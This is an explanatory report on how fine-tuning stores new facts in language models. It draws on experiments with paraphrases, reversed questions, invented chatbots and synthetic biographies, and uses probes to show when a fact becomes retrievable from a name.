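# What fine-tuning on a fact teaches a language model: evidence from paraphrases and reversed questions

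## What might a model learn when it is fine-tuned on a fact?

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and returns a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. The model stores what it learns in training in its weights, the millions or billions of numbers that determine how it turns text into probabilities. People who run these models often want to add information to the weights after the main training, such as a change in the law or a new product. They usually do this by fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller, chosen set of texts.

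A fine-tuned model can normally complete the sentences it was trained on, but it is much less certain that it can use them in any other way. Researchers have found that models often cannot use a new fact unless the training texts state it in many wordings. They have also found that a model trained only on "A is B" may fail to produce A when given B, which they call the reversal curse. To interpret these findings as evidence of what the model learned, we first need to know what fine-tuning changes in its weights.

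### Next-token prediction

Pretraining (the main training run) and fine-tuning both train a model to predict the next token. At each position in a training text, the model uses the tokens so far to assign a probability to each candidate for the next one. The textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) gives the penalty at each position as the negative logarithm of the probability assigned to the token that actually comes next. A probability of 0.5 gives a penalty of about 0.7, and a probability of 0.01 gives about 4.6. An algorithm then calculates how much each weight contributed to the penalty and adjusts it slightly to reduce the penalty, which makes the correct token more probable.

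Multiplied together, the probabilities at all the positions give the probability of the whole text:

P(text) = P(token 1) × P(token 2, given token 1) × P(token 3, given tokens 1 and 2) × …

So training raises the probability of the training texts, read from left to right, in the order in which somebody wrote them.

A language model also answers questions by predicting the next token. In Jurafsky and Martin's example, the model receives "Q: Who wrote the book 'The Origin of Species'? A:" and "Charles" is a likely next token. Once "Charles" is added to the text, "Darwin" becomes likely. A question about a trained fact is therefore another text for the model to continue, usually one that did not occur in training.

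### A fact in the prompt and a fact in the weights

A model can get a fact from its prompt or from training. As Jurafsky and Martin point out, prompting does not change the weights, only the context and the activations, which are the intermediate values that the network computes while it processes a text. Once the prompt is deleted, the model no longer has the fact. Training stores the fact only in the weights. Transformers are the network design behind nearly all current language models. *Transformers generalize differently from information stored in context vs in weights* (2022) calls the two routes "in-context learning" and "in-weights learning".

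O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues (2026), in *Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?*, put the contrast formally. Let θ₀ be the weights before fine-tuning, θ₁ the weights after it, *f* the fact and *x* a question about it. One can then compare

- the original model with the fact in its prompt: P(answer, given *f* and *x*) under θ₀
- the fine-tuned model with the question alone: P(answer, given *x*) under θ₁

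When a model is fine-tuned on a fact, any effect of the fact must come from the difference between the original weights θ₀ and the fine-tuned weights θ₁. The same model's answers with the fact in its prompt provide a baseline. If it gets a hard question wrong even then, the error comes from its reasoning rather than from fine-tuning.

### One sentence, probability by probability

Take the invented fact "Daphne Barrington directed 'A Journey Through Time'", adapted from a training sentence that Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *The Reversal Curse*, used. Neither the director nor the film exists, so pretraining cannot have supplied the connection. If every word is one token, training on this sentence directly raises the following probabilities:

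- "Barrington", given "Daphne"
- "directed", given "Daphne Barrington"
- "A", given "Daphne Barrington directed"
- "Journey", given "Daphne Barrington directed 'A"
- "Through", and then "Time", each given everything before it

It also raises the probability of "Daphne" as an opening word. The items on the list are not equally important. The link between the woman and the film matters most at the start of the title, where the model has only her name and a verb to predict from. By the time it reaches "Time", the words "A Journey Through" already narrow the options considerably.

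Training on this sentence does not directly raise the probability of "Daphne" given "'A Journey Through Time' was directed by", because the model never has to predict the name from the title. It also does not directly raise the probability of "yes" after "Did Daphne Barrington direct 'A Journey Through Time'?". Probability theory doesn't require these values to rise either. Although a human reader treats the active sentence and its passive counterpart as one fact, they are different strings, and a model can assign a high probability to one and a tiny probability to the other without mathematical inconsistency.

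Indirect effects are another matter. The same weights compute every prediction, so a step taken for one text shifts the predictions on others. For a small training step on text *u*, the effect on another text *o* is roughly

change in log P(*o*) ≈ step size × (gradient of log P(*o*) · gradient of log P(*u*))

where a gradient is the list of directions in which the weights would have to move to make that text more probable, and the dot measures how far two such lists agree. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) analyses fine-tuning with a term of this kind, a measure of how similar two examples are in the model's gradient space. If "The film Daphne Barrington made is" depends on much the same weights as the trained sentence, its correct ending becomes more likely too, though nobody trained on it. If the overlap is near zero, it stays where it was. What a model learns beyond the exact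 words depends on how far this overlap reaches.

### Three hypotheses

The narrowest view is that the model has learned a *memorised string*. It can complete the sentence when given the original opening words, but not when the opening is changed, much as someone might finish a line of a song in a language they do not speak.

A *directional association* is more general. Given the name and a question about what she directed, the model can produce the title however the question is worded. But the association runs only from the name to the title, so it doesn't help the model produce the name when given the title.

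The most generous hypothesis is that the model has gained *declarative knowledge*, meaning stored content that it can use regardless of the question's wording, direction or task. The model could then use the name, the title and the relation between them in any computation that involves them, roughly as it can when the sentence is in the prompt.

In *Language Models as Knowledge Bases*, Heinzerling and Inui (2020) proposed a similar scheme earlier. They expected a model that memorises statements to show rote memorisation, generic association or fact memorisation. Rote memorisation is close to learning the string, and fact memorisation is close to declarative knowledge. Generic association is cruder than the directional association described above, because the model links subject to object and ignores the relation. It might answer "Hawaii" to any question about Barack Obama. A directional association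 respects the relation, so a model asked where Barrington was born should not reply with a film title.

The definition of declarative knowledge needs some defence, since researchers disagree widely about what a model must do to count as knowing a fact. According to *Open Problems and a Hypothetical Path Forward in LLM Knowledge Paradigms* (2025), the most common definition requires only that the model answer the corresponding question correctly. A model that had merely memorised a string could pass that test if the question matched the trained wording. *Defining Knowledge* (Fierro, Dhar and colleagues, 2024) formalises a much stricter philosophical account, on which a system that knows something must also believe everything that follows from it, a standard no person meets. The paper also describes a pragmatic account, on which a system that knows something must be able to use it to make correct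 predictions about relevant related matters. A model falls short of this if, in the paper's example, it can complete "Lionel Messi plays for Inter Miami" but cannot predict that he lives in Miami.

The working definition in this report is close to the pragmatic account. To meet it, a model must be able to use the fact across different wordings, directions and tasks, but only where the same model could do so with the fact in its prompt. The definition leaves aside whether the model has beliefs or justifications for them.

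### What each hypothesis predicts

The hypotheses make different predictions for six kinds of test. The two-hop question requires combining two facts, so for that test, suppose that training also included the sentence "'A Journey Through Time' opened the Harrow Film Festival".

| Test | Example | Memorised string | Directional association | Declarative knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained wording | "Daphne Barrington directed …" | Correct | Correct | Correct |
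| Reworded question | "Which film did Daphne Barrington make?" | Fails | Correct | Correct |
| Reversed question | "Who directed 'A Journey Through Time'?" | Fails | Fails | Correct |
| Yes/no question | "Did Daphne Barrington direct 'A Journey Through Time'?" | No better than chance | Uncertain; may lean towards "yes" because the pair fits | "Yes" here, and "no" when the question names another director |
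| Two-hop question | "Which festival opened with the film Daphne Barrington directed?" | Fails | Fails if the model must answer at once; may succeed if it writes the title down first | Correct, if the model can combine the same two facts when both are in the prompt |
| Acting on the fact | "Write a letter inviting Daphne Barrington to speak after a screening of her film" | Leaves the film out or invents one | Names the film if the letter reaches a phrase that calls for the title | Names the film and treats her as its director throughout |

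Only the reversed question clearly separates an association from knowledge, which explains much of the attention it has received. The yes/no question is harder to interpret because it supplies both the name and the title, so the model only has to recognise the pairing, not produce either part. *The Future of Facts* (2026) treats recall and recognition as separate capabilities for this reason.

In the two-hop row, much depends on whether the model may write out a chain of thought (reasoning steps before its answer). Once the model has written the title, the title can cue the festival, so two one-way links are enough. *Out-of-Context Reasoning in LLMs* (Evans, 2026) reserves the term "out-of-context reasoning" for conclusions reached without writing such steps. Its example is the question of who won the Nobel Prize for literature in the year Taylor Swift was born. To answer "Camilo José Cela"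 immediately, a model has to work out the year, 1989, without writing it.

Acting on a fact differs from stating it, as an example from O'Neill and colleagues shows. They invented a metal, Zorvathine, that melts when cooled below −10 °C. A recall question asks how the metal behaves. An application question asks how to turn solid Zorvathine into a liquid, and the right answer is to cool it. They also ask whether a Zorvathine vessel would stay solid while holding liquid nitrogen. A model might respond by repeating that Zorvathine melts below −10 °C, which is true but doesn't answer the question. To catch such cases, they grade every response twice, once leniently for containing the fact and once strictly for drawing the requested conclusion.

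### Why one answer rarely decides

Suppose a fine-tuned model fails to name the director of "A Journey Through Time". In the table, this counts as evidence against declarative knowledge, but the model may have learned the fact and still not state it. Berglund and colleagues concede that their own reversal test has this problem. Language models learn to predict what people would write, so a model that had inferred the reversed fact "might not 'tell us'" when prompted. On many web pages, for example, an obscure film question is followed by someone saying they don't know the answer.

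The generated answer is also a coarse measure of knowledge, because it can change with the phrasing of the question and the method for picking tokens from the probabilities. *Inside-Out* (Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues, 2025) therefore defines knowledge by ranking. It pairs each correct answer with each plausible wrong one and measures the share of pairs in which the model scores the correct answer higher, averaged over all phrasings of the question. A model that ranked Barrington above nine of ten rival directors would score 0.9 on that question, even if it generated the tenth rival's name as its answer. Each answer's score may come from the model's output probabilities or from a probe, a simple classifier trained to read information from the model's internal activations. This measure can detect a fact that the model never states, but it is more lenient than the working definition above,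 because a fact that a probe can read may not affect the model's own answers.

In *Learning a Fact Is Not Learning How to Retrieve It*, Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) describe another reason why a failure on a reworded question is ambiguous. Suppose a model completes "The capital of X is" correctly but fails after "– Capital of X:". It may have learned the fact only weakly, or it may have learned the fact well but never learned to retrieve it through a list entry. Ordinary fine-tuning teaches the fact and its form together, so the error alone cannot show which explanation is right.

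Correct answers can also mislead, because a model may guess from prior knowledge. If the trained fact were that a Japanese director was born in Tokyo, a correct answer would prove little. Using invented facts reduces this risk, and so does testing the model before training. Dai, Rao and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Mechanistically Understanding Why Memorized Knowledge Fails to Generalize*, build two-hop questions from real biomedical and academic facts, and for their analysis of the model's internals they discard any item that the original model could already answer. With yes/no questions, a guess is right half the time, and a model that always said "yes" would get every true pairing right. Berglund, Stickland and colleagues (2023), in *Taken out of context*, credit a model with using a training document on the assumption that it would not have guessed the same answer without that document.

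A model may also respond to surface cues. If a prompt shares words with a memorised sentence, those words may trigger the rest of the sentence even if the model has not learned how its parts relate. Meinke and Evans (2023), in *Tell, don't show*, treat this kind of keyword matching as the rival explanation to rule out before concluding that a model has drawn a consequence from a trained statement. Control facts help to rule it out. Heinzerling and Inui trained their model on both where each person was born and where that person died, so that the name alone could not determine the answer. For Barrington, a second sentence about a film she produced but did not direct would serve the same purpose. Doubt remains even with such controls. Evans writes that "often we do not know for sure" whether a model reasoned its way to an answer or memorised it.

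The pattern of results across several tests of one fact can distinguish these possibilities when compared with results from the same model before fine-tuning and from the same model with the fact in its prompt. Even then, the results may not match any single column of the table. The memorised string and declarative knowledge are the ends of a range, with directional association somewhere between them. A model might answer lightly reworded questions about a fact but not heavily reworded ones, or yes/no questions but not two-hop ones. Different facts in one model may also lie at different points on the range, since some will have appeared in more wordings, in both directions, or alongside related material from pretraining. Average accuracy can hide these differences. A score of 50 per cent on reworded questions could mean that the model correctly answers every wording for half of the facts,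 or half of the wordings for every fact.

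## Why did models act on new facts only after seeing them paraphrased?

Acting on a fact is the most demanding of the six tests above, and was among the first that researchers tried. In *Taken out of context* (September 2023), Berglund and colleagues fine-tuned models on descriptions of invented chatbots, then checked whether the models could behave like those chatbots. Their main model was the base version of GPT-3-175B, a 2020 OpenAI model that had not been trained to follow instructions. Evans, who managed the project, now describes the 2023 papers in this area as early work on weaker models. The scores are therefore out of date, but later researchers have kept using the design, and the question it raised is still partly open.

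### The chatbot experiments

Berglund and colleagues used seven chatbots, each with an animal's name and one task. Pangolin answers in German, for instance, and Aardvark gives the international calling code of a country when given the country's name. The training texts described these tasks but never showed a chatbot performing one. At test time, the model received a line such as "Pangolin is given the input 'What's the weather like?'", followed by "Pangolin:", and had to continue the text. A reply in German counted as correct. The researchers used 100 questions per chatbot and averaged the accuracy over all seven.

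To succeed, a model has to recall the description from the name and then follow the description instead of repeating it, without writing out any reasoning. GPT-3 had already learned German in pretraining, so fine-tuning only had to attach that skill to a new name.

The first attempt used one sentence per chatbot, copied 300 times. After fine-tuning, GPT-3-175B scored at most 6 per cent, up from 2 per cent before, and Berglund and colleagues attributed the difference to noise in the automatic grading of one task. Training for five passes through the copies gave a lower score than training for one pass.

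They then had ChatGPT write 300 versions of each description in different styles. One version of "The Pangolin AI replies in German" was "Want German? Talk to Pangolin". They checked by hand that no version contained an example of the task. Accuracy rose to 17 per cent with 300 paraphrases in place of 300 copies. It rose to 37 per cent when they also added three more chatbots to the training data, with 50 demonstrations of each. Those demonstrations could teach the model that a chatbot's description predicts its behaviour, but not how any of the seven tested chatbots behaves.

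Even in this most favourable condition, the average hid large differences between tasks:

| Chatbot | Task | GPT-3-175B | LLaMA-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quokka | Reply to everything with "I am helpful, harmless, and honest" | 100% | 76% |
| Raccoon | Give the antonym of an adjective | 70% | 51% |
| Aardvark | Give a country's calling code | 60% | 0% |
| Narwhal | Label a text as positive or negative | 10% | 15% |
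| Kakapo | Extract the name from a text | 10% | 2% |
| Pangolin | Answer in German | 0% | 9% |
| Albatross | Answer incorrectly | 0% | 1% |

Quokka's task amounts to reciting a memorised sentence. A model that succeeded only at this task would average 14 per cent, so the 17 per cent that GPT-3 reached without demonstrations could come almost entirely from one easy chatbot. GPT-3 scored 10 per cent on Narwhal's task, where guessing "positive" or "negative" at random would be right about half the time, so it was mostly not attempting the task.

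Recalling a description was much easier than acting on it. Given enough paraphrases, even the smallest GPT-3 models reached top scores when prompts in new wordings asked what a chatbot does, although the grading only looked for keywords. The same small models improved much less at behaving as described. Part of that shortfall is unrelated to fine-tuning, because small models also performed the tasks worse than larger ones when the description was in the prompt. But models of every size did better with the description in the prompt than with it only in the weights.

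A harder version of the test required models to combine two documents. Some training texts described Pangolin's task, and others linked Pangolin to an invented company, Latent. The test prompt mentioned only "Latent's AI assistant" or a similar alias, so it shared no keyword with the text describing the task. Meta's LLaMA-13B had the best average score, 9 per cent. Berglund and colleagues still thought that some models had combined the documents, because with one prompt wording GPT-3 answered in German on most of the test questions, which is hard to explain otherwise. Without German, the average scores for most prompt wordings were close to zero. The zero for Pangolin in the table comes from a different prompt wording on the easier, one-document test, so a model's apparent ability could depend heavily on a few words in the prompt.

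Further training could greatly amplify even a weak effect. Berglund and colleagues fine-tuned LLaMA-7B on the paraphrased descriptions and then applied reinforcement learning, which strengthens responses that earn a high reward. The prompt asked for a film review and did not mention German. A positive review earned up to 1 point, and a review in German earned 10 more. Within 500 steps, the models were answering in German 88 per cent of the time. Control models, whose training data lacked only the Pangolin descriptions, never earned the bonus. This result is consistent with the low scores in the table, because reinforcement learning needs only an occasional German reply to build on.

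### What "necessary and sufficient" meant

Berglund and colleagues concluded that paraphrasing was "necessary and sufficient" for out-of-context reasoning in their setup. They counted any accuracy clearly above the 2 per cent baseline as out-of-context reasoning. Training on paraphrases without demonstrations was enough to beat the baseline, although the model still failed on 83 per cent of the questions. Without paraphrases, accuracy stayed at the baseline even when the training data included demonstrations.

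Models needed paraphrases to act on a description, but they could recall one after training on a single wording. In another experiment in the same paper, GPT-3 was trained on conflicting descriptions of 60 chatbots from two invented news sources, with no paraphrases. For some of the chatbots, demonstrations showed which source was right. When asked to state the tasks of the others, the model gave the more reliable source's version at least 92 per cent of the time, provided that source had been right in at least three-quarters of the demonstrated cases.

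The main evidence for the claim about paraphrases comes from experiments that increased the share of paraphrases in the training set while keeping its size fixed. Accuracy was about zero with no paraphrases and well above the baseline when they made up 10 per cent of the set. After publication, Evans wrote online that the two-document result had appeared only with ten or more paraphrases of every fact, and that the team had no good scientific understanding of why they helped. Evans added that there were some obvious hypotheses, but the team had not tested them properly.

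### Three possible explanations

One hypothesis is that paraphrases leave the name as the only reliable cue. Suppose every training text about Pangolin reads "The Pangolin chatbot responds in German". The model can then predict "German" from any of the five preceding words. If "responds in" appears in no other chatbot's description, it works as well as the name does. The test prompt contains the name but not that phrase, so having learned to predict "German" from the phrase doesn't help. Across 300 different wordings, only the name and a few keywords recur, so the model has to connect the name to the task to predict all of them well. Berglund and colleagues encouraged this connection by discarding any paraphrase that lacked certain required words, such as "German".

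Paraphrases might also prevent overfitting, which is when a model becomes so specialised to its training examples that it does worse on everything else. A model predicts a sentence almost perfectly after training on a modest number of copies. Further copies add no new information, but they can keep pushing the weights towards that exact string and away from other responses the model might have given when the name appeared.

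Or some of the paraphrases might happen to supply the order or format that the test requires. "Want German? Talk to Pangolin" puts the language before the name, and so trains the model to get from the task to the chatbot. That doesn't help much with the one-document test, which runs from name to task, as the original sentence did. It is more plausible for the two-document test, where the model must get from Latent to Pangolin. A text that mentions Latent first trains exactly that step, and the paraphrases included both orders. Evans thought it likely that the paraphrases had shuffled the keywords but doubted that this alone would be enough. (For reversed questions order matters a great deal, and paraphrases that keep the original order do not help.)

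The fixed-size sweep rules out the simpler explanation that paraphrases help by giving the model more text to learn from. It doesn't distinguish among the other three explanations, because replacing a copy with a paraphrase simultaneously removes one repetition of the string, adds one context in which the name stays constant, and adds one more chance of matching the test. The result at 10 per cent counts somewhat against overfitting. If the mixture was the same for every chatbot, each original sentence still appeared about 270 times, yet about 30 rewordings made a difference.

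Diluting the copies with ordinary text would have tested overfitting more directly. Berglund and colleagues mixed the paraphrased descriptions with web text, which made up as much as 80 per cent of the training set, and accuracy fell only modestly. They did not dilute the copies, which might have shown whether models trained on them would still fail.

### How many paraphrases are enough?

Later experiments suggest that models need far fewer than 300 paraphrases of a fact to answer simple questions about it. *Knowledge-Instruct* (2025) fine-tuned a Llama model on facts about companies, starting with one statement of each fact and then adding as many as five paraphrases. Accuracy rose with each addition and began to level off at around three.

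Adding more paraphrases of the same kind did not help the chatbots, according to *Some Quick Follow-Up Experiments to "Taken out of context"*, a blog post that used the same setup with a later GPT-3 model. Its author therefore asked GPT-4 for stranger paraphrases, written as reports, poems and advertisements. In one, Narwhal "proudly presents the Sentiment Detective!" These raised accuracy on calling codes by 70 per cent and on German from zero to 20 per cent, with gains of about 8 per cent for names and sentiment and none for the other tasks. A further batch of odd paraphrases added nothing, which suggests that a new kind of variation can produce large gains at first and then stop helping.

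The same post casts some doubt on what the original scores measured. When a prompt named Australia, the graders accepted "The calling code is +61" as an answer given without reasoning. But once the model has written "calling code", it can produce the number from what it learned in pretraining. Fine-tuning only has to provide a one-way association from the chatbot's name to the phrase "calling code". Counting only bare answers such as "+61" lowered accuracy from 34 to 17 per cent. Adding examples of bare answers to the prompt brought accuracy back to about the earlier level, which suggests that the model could often do the task in one step when the prompt made the expected kind of answer clear. However, two of those examples showed Raccoon and Quokka responding, which revealed those two chatbots' tasks.

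Even for stronger models, training on many paraphrases is not enough for every use of a fact. In *Out-of-Context Abduction*, Imran, Lamb and Atkinson (2025) reused Pangolin and Albatross and added Axolotl, a chatbot that prefers words beginning with a vowel. They trained GPT-4o and the smaller GPT-4o mini on 300 generated question-and-answer descriptions of each chatbot. They then put examples of a chatbot's replies into the prompt as the model's own and asked the model for its name. GPT-4o could identify itself as Pangolin but not as Albatross or Axolotl, and it was less likely to give Axolotl's name after the vowel-heavy examples than with no examples. GPT-4o mini failed on all three. Since this test runs from behaviour to name, it is closer to a reversed question than to the original task.

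O'Neill and colleagues provide the clearest recent evidence that variety helps a model use a fact. They trained Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters on either one statement repeated in two fixed formats or 24 varied examples. Models trained on the repeated statement often stated the fact without drawing the requested conclusion, so they scored 26 to 28 percentage points lower under strict grading than under lenient grading. With varied examples, the difference was 3 to 4 points. Training on the repeated statement for 192 steps instead of 24 did not consistently improve performance on questions that required using the fact, just as five passes had not helped GPT-3.

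Some of their varied examples stated a consequence of the fact, so the model could have learned its conclusions directly from the training data. O'Neill and colleagues checked this by training only on 24 prompts that asked for the fact or restated it. The difference between the grades still shrank, from 27.4 to 5.4 points, so varied ways of stating a fact were enough for the model to apply it in ways the training data had not shown. However, the prompts also gave the model practice in answering questions, so this control does not rule out that the question format helped.

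### Does repetition cause overfitting?

In *Knowledge Acquisition During Pre-training?*, Lee, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested overfitting more directly. They continued pretraining OLMo-2 models on scientific papers, court opinions and medical case reports too recent to be in the original training data. Each training step mixed these documents with general text. Some runs repeated the original documents, and others cycled through the originals and nine paraphrases of each.

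With 64 texts per training step, the 7-billion-parameter model got better at questions that required an inference from the original documents for about 20 repetitions of those documents, then got sharply worse. With paraphrases, it kept improving for about 40 exposures. Larger steps, which contain more general text, also prevented the decline, and at 256 texts per step plain repetition did almost as well as paraphrasing. So paraphrases helped with inference questions mostly by preventing a decline that more general text could also prevent.

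Questions about facts stated in the documents followed a different pattern. With few texts per training step, paraphrasing helped models of 7 billion parameters and above, but adding general text did almost nothing for models trained on repeated originals. If overfitting were the only problem, the general text should have helped too. Lee and colleagues attribute the difference to wording, because their questions reworded each sentence as a self-contained statement and a model that has memorised a sentence verbatim is less able to apply it to a reworded version. At 256 texts per step, the advantage of paraphrases disappeared, and for two model sizes it reversed.

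These step sizes may explain why earlier studies disagreed about whether paraphrasing helps. They are also relevant to the chatbots, because GPT-3 trained on only 8 texts per step, with no general text among them, and on hundreds of copies of every sentence. One would expect severe overfitting under those conditions.

O'Neill and colleagues found related damage when they trained a model on twenty facts in succession. When each fact was trained as a repeated statement, the model answered only 1 per cent of questions about the earlier facts correctly at the end, compared with 46 per cent when each was trained with varied examples. Accuracy on an earlier fact depended on how the later facts had been trained, while repeating or varying the earlier fact itself made no clear difference. For the repeated facts that the model could no longer use at all, 69 per cent of its wrong answers contained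 material from a fact it had learned later.

We would expect such intrusions if a model had learned to produce the sentence it was last trained on, whatever the question. They also fit the idea that the name had not become the cue, since the questions named one thing and the model replied with facts about another. O'Neill and colleagues point out that training on one repeated sentence moves the weights further than training for the same number of steps on varied examples, so some of the forgetting may come from the size of the change rather than the narrowness of the data.

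### Which kinds of variation help?

If paraphrases work by supplying the format of the test, then rewording a fact only as other statements should help little when the test takes another form. Jang and colleagues found this in Pythia-410M, a small model. They trained two versions of it on the same invented countries and capitals, one using only plain statements and the other using statements, questions, commands and two further forms. They then trained both versions on new countries, always with the wording "The capital of X is Y." When prompted with a list entry, "– Capital of X:", which neither version had seen in training, the first version gave the right capital 0 per cent of the time and the second 97.7 per cent.

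The second version had learned from other facts how to answer in more than one form. Overfitting can't explain the difference between the versions, because both trained on identical repetitions of the new facts. The simple form of the name-as-cue hypothesis can't explain it either, because none of the new facts had a paraphrase that might have singled out the name. The kind of exposure also mattered. In a comparison with 5 per cent exposure to other wordings, accuracy on list entries reached 38.1 per cent with varied forms of request and 0.3 per cent with reworded statements.

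This is harder to reconcile with the chatbot results. There, too, the model could learn from other examples how to use a description, but demonstrations alone achieved nothing. The experiments differ in scale, with three demonstrated chatbots in one and 1,000 countries in the other, and in difficulty, since completing a list entry is much simpler than following a description. The blog post on the chatbots reports another result that doesn't fit easily. Including varied prompt formats in the training data lowered accuracy from 40 to 32 per cent.

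Park, Zhang and Tanaka (2025) also found, in *New News*, that the kind of text mattered more than rewording as such. They wrote 75 invented news items with multiple-choice questions about their consequences. For example, one item defines the "addiplication" of x and y as (x + y) · y, and the model has to find the addiplication of 3 and 4, which is 28. They put the news in a Qwen2.5 model's prompt and had it generate paraphrases, implications, or question-answer pairs, then trained the model on this text without the news. In one run with the 14-billion-parameter model, paraphrases were ineffective, while implications and question-answer pairs both produced large gains. Question-answer pairs worked best overall, and on mathematics and coding they brought the larger models nearly to the accuracy they had with the news in the prompt. The gain from these pairs could come from their resemblance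 to the test or from making the model work through what the news implies.

Lee and colleagues' results suggest that format does not fully explain the effect in larger models. They rewrote each document as a blog post, a textbook chapter and a set of questions and answers, and kept the total amount of relevant text constant. In a run that closely followed the original pretraining, the 7-billion-parameter model answered 41.7 per cent of multiple-choice inference questions correctly after training on originals and paraphrases, barely more than the 41.3 per cent it scored before. After training only on the rewritten genres, it scored 50.9 per cent. The three genres worked about equally well, whereas the questions and answers should have worked better than the textbook chapters if resemblance to the test were what mattered. The rewritten texts contained the exact target phrases less often than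 the originals did, although they may still have stated some of the tested conclusions in other words.

Park and colleagues also found that question-answer pairs lost nearly all of their training benefit, at every model size, when the news item came directly before each pair in the training text. They suggest that the model could read the answer off the preceding text, so the answer was easy to predict and training changed the weights little. On this view, a varied example is useful when the model has to produce the content of the fact from only the name or something equally brief. The name-as-cue hypothesis is similar, but it also makes a claim about where the model stores the connection, which a model's answers alone cannot confirm.

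## What do paraphrases change inside the model?

If paraphrases work by making the name the cue for a fact, they should change how a model stores that fact. A model trained on paraphrases should have the fact available as soon as it has processed the name. Allen-Zhu and Li (2023) tested this in *Physics of Language Models* by examining the activations of small models they had trained from scratch.

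### The biography experiments

Allen-Zhu and Li invented 100,000 people and gave each a unique name and six facts: birth date, birth city, university, major, employer and the employer's city. One of them, Anya Briar Forger, was born on October 2, 1996 in Princeton, studied communications at MIT, and works for Meta Platforms in Menlo Park. In the basic version of the data, each person has one six-sentence biography, with the facts always in the same order and the name only in the first sentence. A program picked the wording of each sentence from about 50 templates.

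Allen-Zhu and Li trained a model with 124 million parameters in two stages. They first trained it only on the biographies, for 540 passes. They then fine-tuned it on questions and answers about half of the people, such as "Which company did Anya Briar Forger work for?", and tested it on the same questions about the other half. The model had trained on the biographies of the people in the test, but never on a question about them. It therefore learned the facts in the first stage, and fine-tuning taught it to answer questions about them.

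After the first stage, the model could recite the biographies almost perfectly, predicting the first token of the six facts correctly more than 99 per cent of the time. But after fine-tuning, it answered only 9.7 per cent of the test questions correctly. Much of that score came from questions about the birth date, the first fact in every biography, which it got right 33 per cent of the time. A model more than five times larger, trained for 1,350 passes, also failed.

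Accuracy rose to 96.6 per cent with five biographies of each person, all worded differently and with their sentences shuffled. The model and training settings were the same as before.

### The position probe

To find out what had changed, Allen-Zhu and Li used probes. For the employer, the procedure was as follows:

1. Freeze the model after the first stage and feed it a biography from its training data.
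2. Record the activations in its last layer at six points, each just before one of the six facts. The point for the employer might be the word "at" in "She had a professional role at".
3. Using half of the people, train a simple classifier to name the employer from the activations at one of these points.
4. Test the classifier on the other half, and repeat for the other points.

The classifier never trains on the people in the test, so it cannot have learned where they work. If it predicts the right employer, that information must already be in the model's activations. The earliest point in the biography where the classifier succeeds shows how much of the text the model needs to retrieve the employer.

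In the model trained on single biographies, the classifier's accuracy was about 2 per cent (guessing would score 1.5 per cent) until the last word before the employer, where it jumped to nearly 100 per cent. In the model trained on five varied biographies, accuracy was 99.9 per cent at the first point, where the model had processed only the name and a few words such as "originated from".

Other versions of the data separate the effect of wording from that of order:

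| Biographies of each person | Questions answered correctly | Employer readable at the first point |
|---|---|---|
| One, in the fixed order | 9.7% | About 2% |
| One, in a random order | 4.4% | 21.4% |
| Five rewordings, all in the fixed order | 41% | 5.5% |
| The same sentences in five random orders | 70% | 97.0% |
| Five rewordings, each in a random order | 96.6% | 99.9% |

Shuffling the facts had more effect than rewording them. Rewording alone brought accuracy on questions to 41 per cent, but the employer, the fifth fact, stayed almost unreadable at the start of the biography. The gain probably came from earlier facts. The birth city, the second fact, became readable at the start for 45 per cent of people, up from 6 per cent. Shuffling alone made the employer readable there for nearly everyone, but the birth city for only 58 per cent. Both changes together made every fact readable there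 for close to 100 per cent of people.

The second row shows that the biographies of each person have to vary. When every person had one biography with the facts in a random order, the order differed from person to person, but the model was trained on each person's facts in only one order. The 21.4 per cent in that row is less impressive than it looks, because the employer comes first in a sixth of these biographies, and in those the first point is also the last word before the employer.

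Replacing every "she" or "he" with the person's full name also tied the employer to the name. When Allen-Zhu and Li did this with one biography per person in the fixed order, the employer became readable early for about half of the people. When they also used five rewordings, still in the fixed order, it was readable at the first point for 98.1 per cent.

In the position probe, the few words after the name might contribute to the result, so Allen-Zhu and Li ran a second probe in which the model received only the name. Across the versions of the data, this probe's accuracy closely tracked the accuracy on questions. This is a correlation, but a strong one, and it supports the idea that fine-tuning on questions succeeds when the name alone is enough to retrieve the fact.

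### How a model can recite a fact without linking it to the name

When the model predicts Forger's employer in her only biography, it can use her name, which appears several sentences back, as well as her birth date, birth city, university and subject, which are all nearer. Allen-Zhu and Li chose birth dates from 67,200 possibilities and universities from 300, which makes about 20 million combinations for 100,000 people. The chance that anyone else was born on October 2, 1996 and went to MIT is about 1 in 200. So her birth date and university together predict that she works at Meta Platforms almost as reliably as her name does.

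The rule is absurd as a statement about the world, but next-token prediction does not penalise it, because it gives the right token every time the biography comes up in training. The rule fails on "Which company did Anya Briar Forger work for?" because that question contains neither the birthday nor the university. The model could still reach the employer by reciting the biography from the beginning, but it has to answer the question immediately.

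This also suggests why order and wording have separate effects. Five rewordings in a fixed order still put the birthday and university before the employer every time, so the faulty rule keeps working. Shuffling breaks the rule because the employer sometimes comes first, leaving the model little except the name to predict it from. Wording can also be a false cue. With about 50 templates per sentence, the first four sentences can be worded in more than 5 million ways, so the choice of phrases nearly identifies the person too, and only rewording removes that cue.

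Allen-Zhu and Li tested the explanation by keeping some facts in pairs. The birth date always came before the birth city, the university before the subject, and the employer before its city, while the pairs appeared in random order. The probe was much more accurate on the second fact of a pair once the first had appeared. More biographies of this kind per person weakened this dependence but did not remove it. The model had linked facts to whatever reliably preceded them, as the explanation predicts.

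### Why varied biographies of some people helped with others

Varied biographies of some people also help the model answer questions about others, so they probably do more than teach it about the people they describe. Allen-Zhu and Li added a second group of 100,000 people, called celebrities, with five reworded and shuffled biographies each. The original people had one biography each, with its sentences in random order. After training on both groups and fine-tuning on questions about the celebrities alone, the model answered 86.8 per cent of questions about the original people correctly, up from 4.4 per cent without the celebrities. With more natural biographies, written by a language model, adding celebrities raised accuracy from 10.0 to 76.3 per cent.

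The celebrities' biographies contained no information about the original people, so they must have changed how the model stored facts about everyone. The probes confirmed that the original people's facts had become easier to read from their names. A plausible explanation is that predicting the celebrities' employers requires a general procedure for getting from a name to an employer. Once the weights implement that procedure, it also helps predict the employer in a biography that appears in only one version, so training can store that fact through the procedure instead of building a separate chain.

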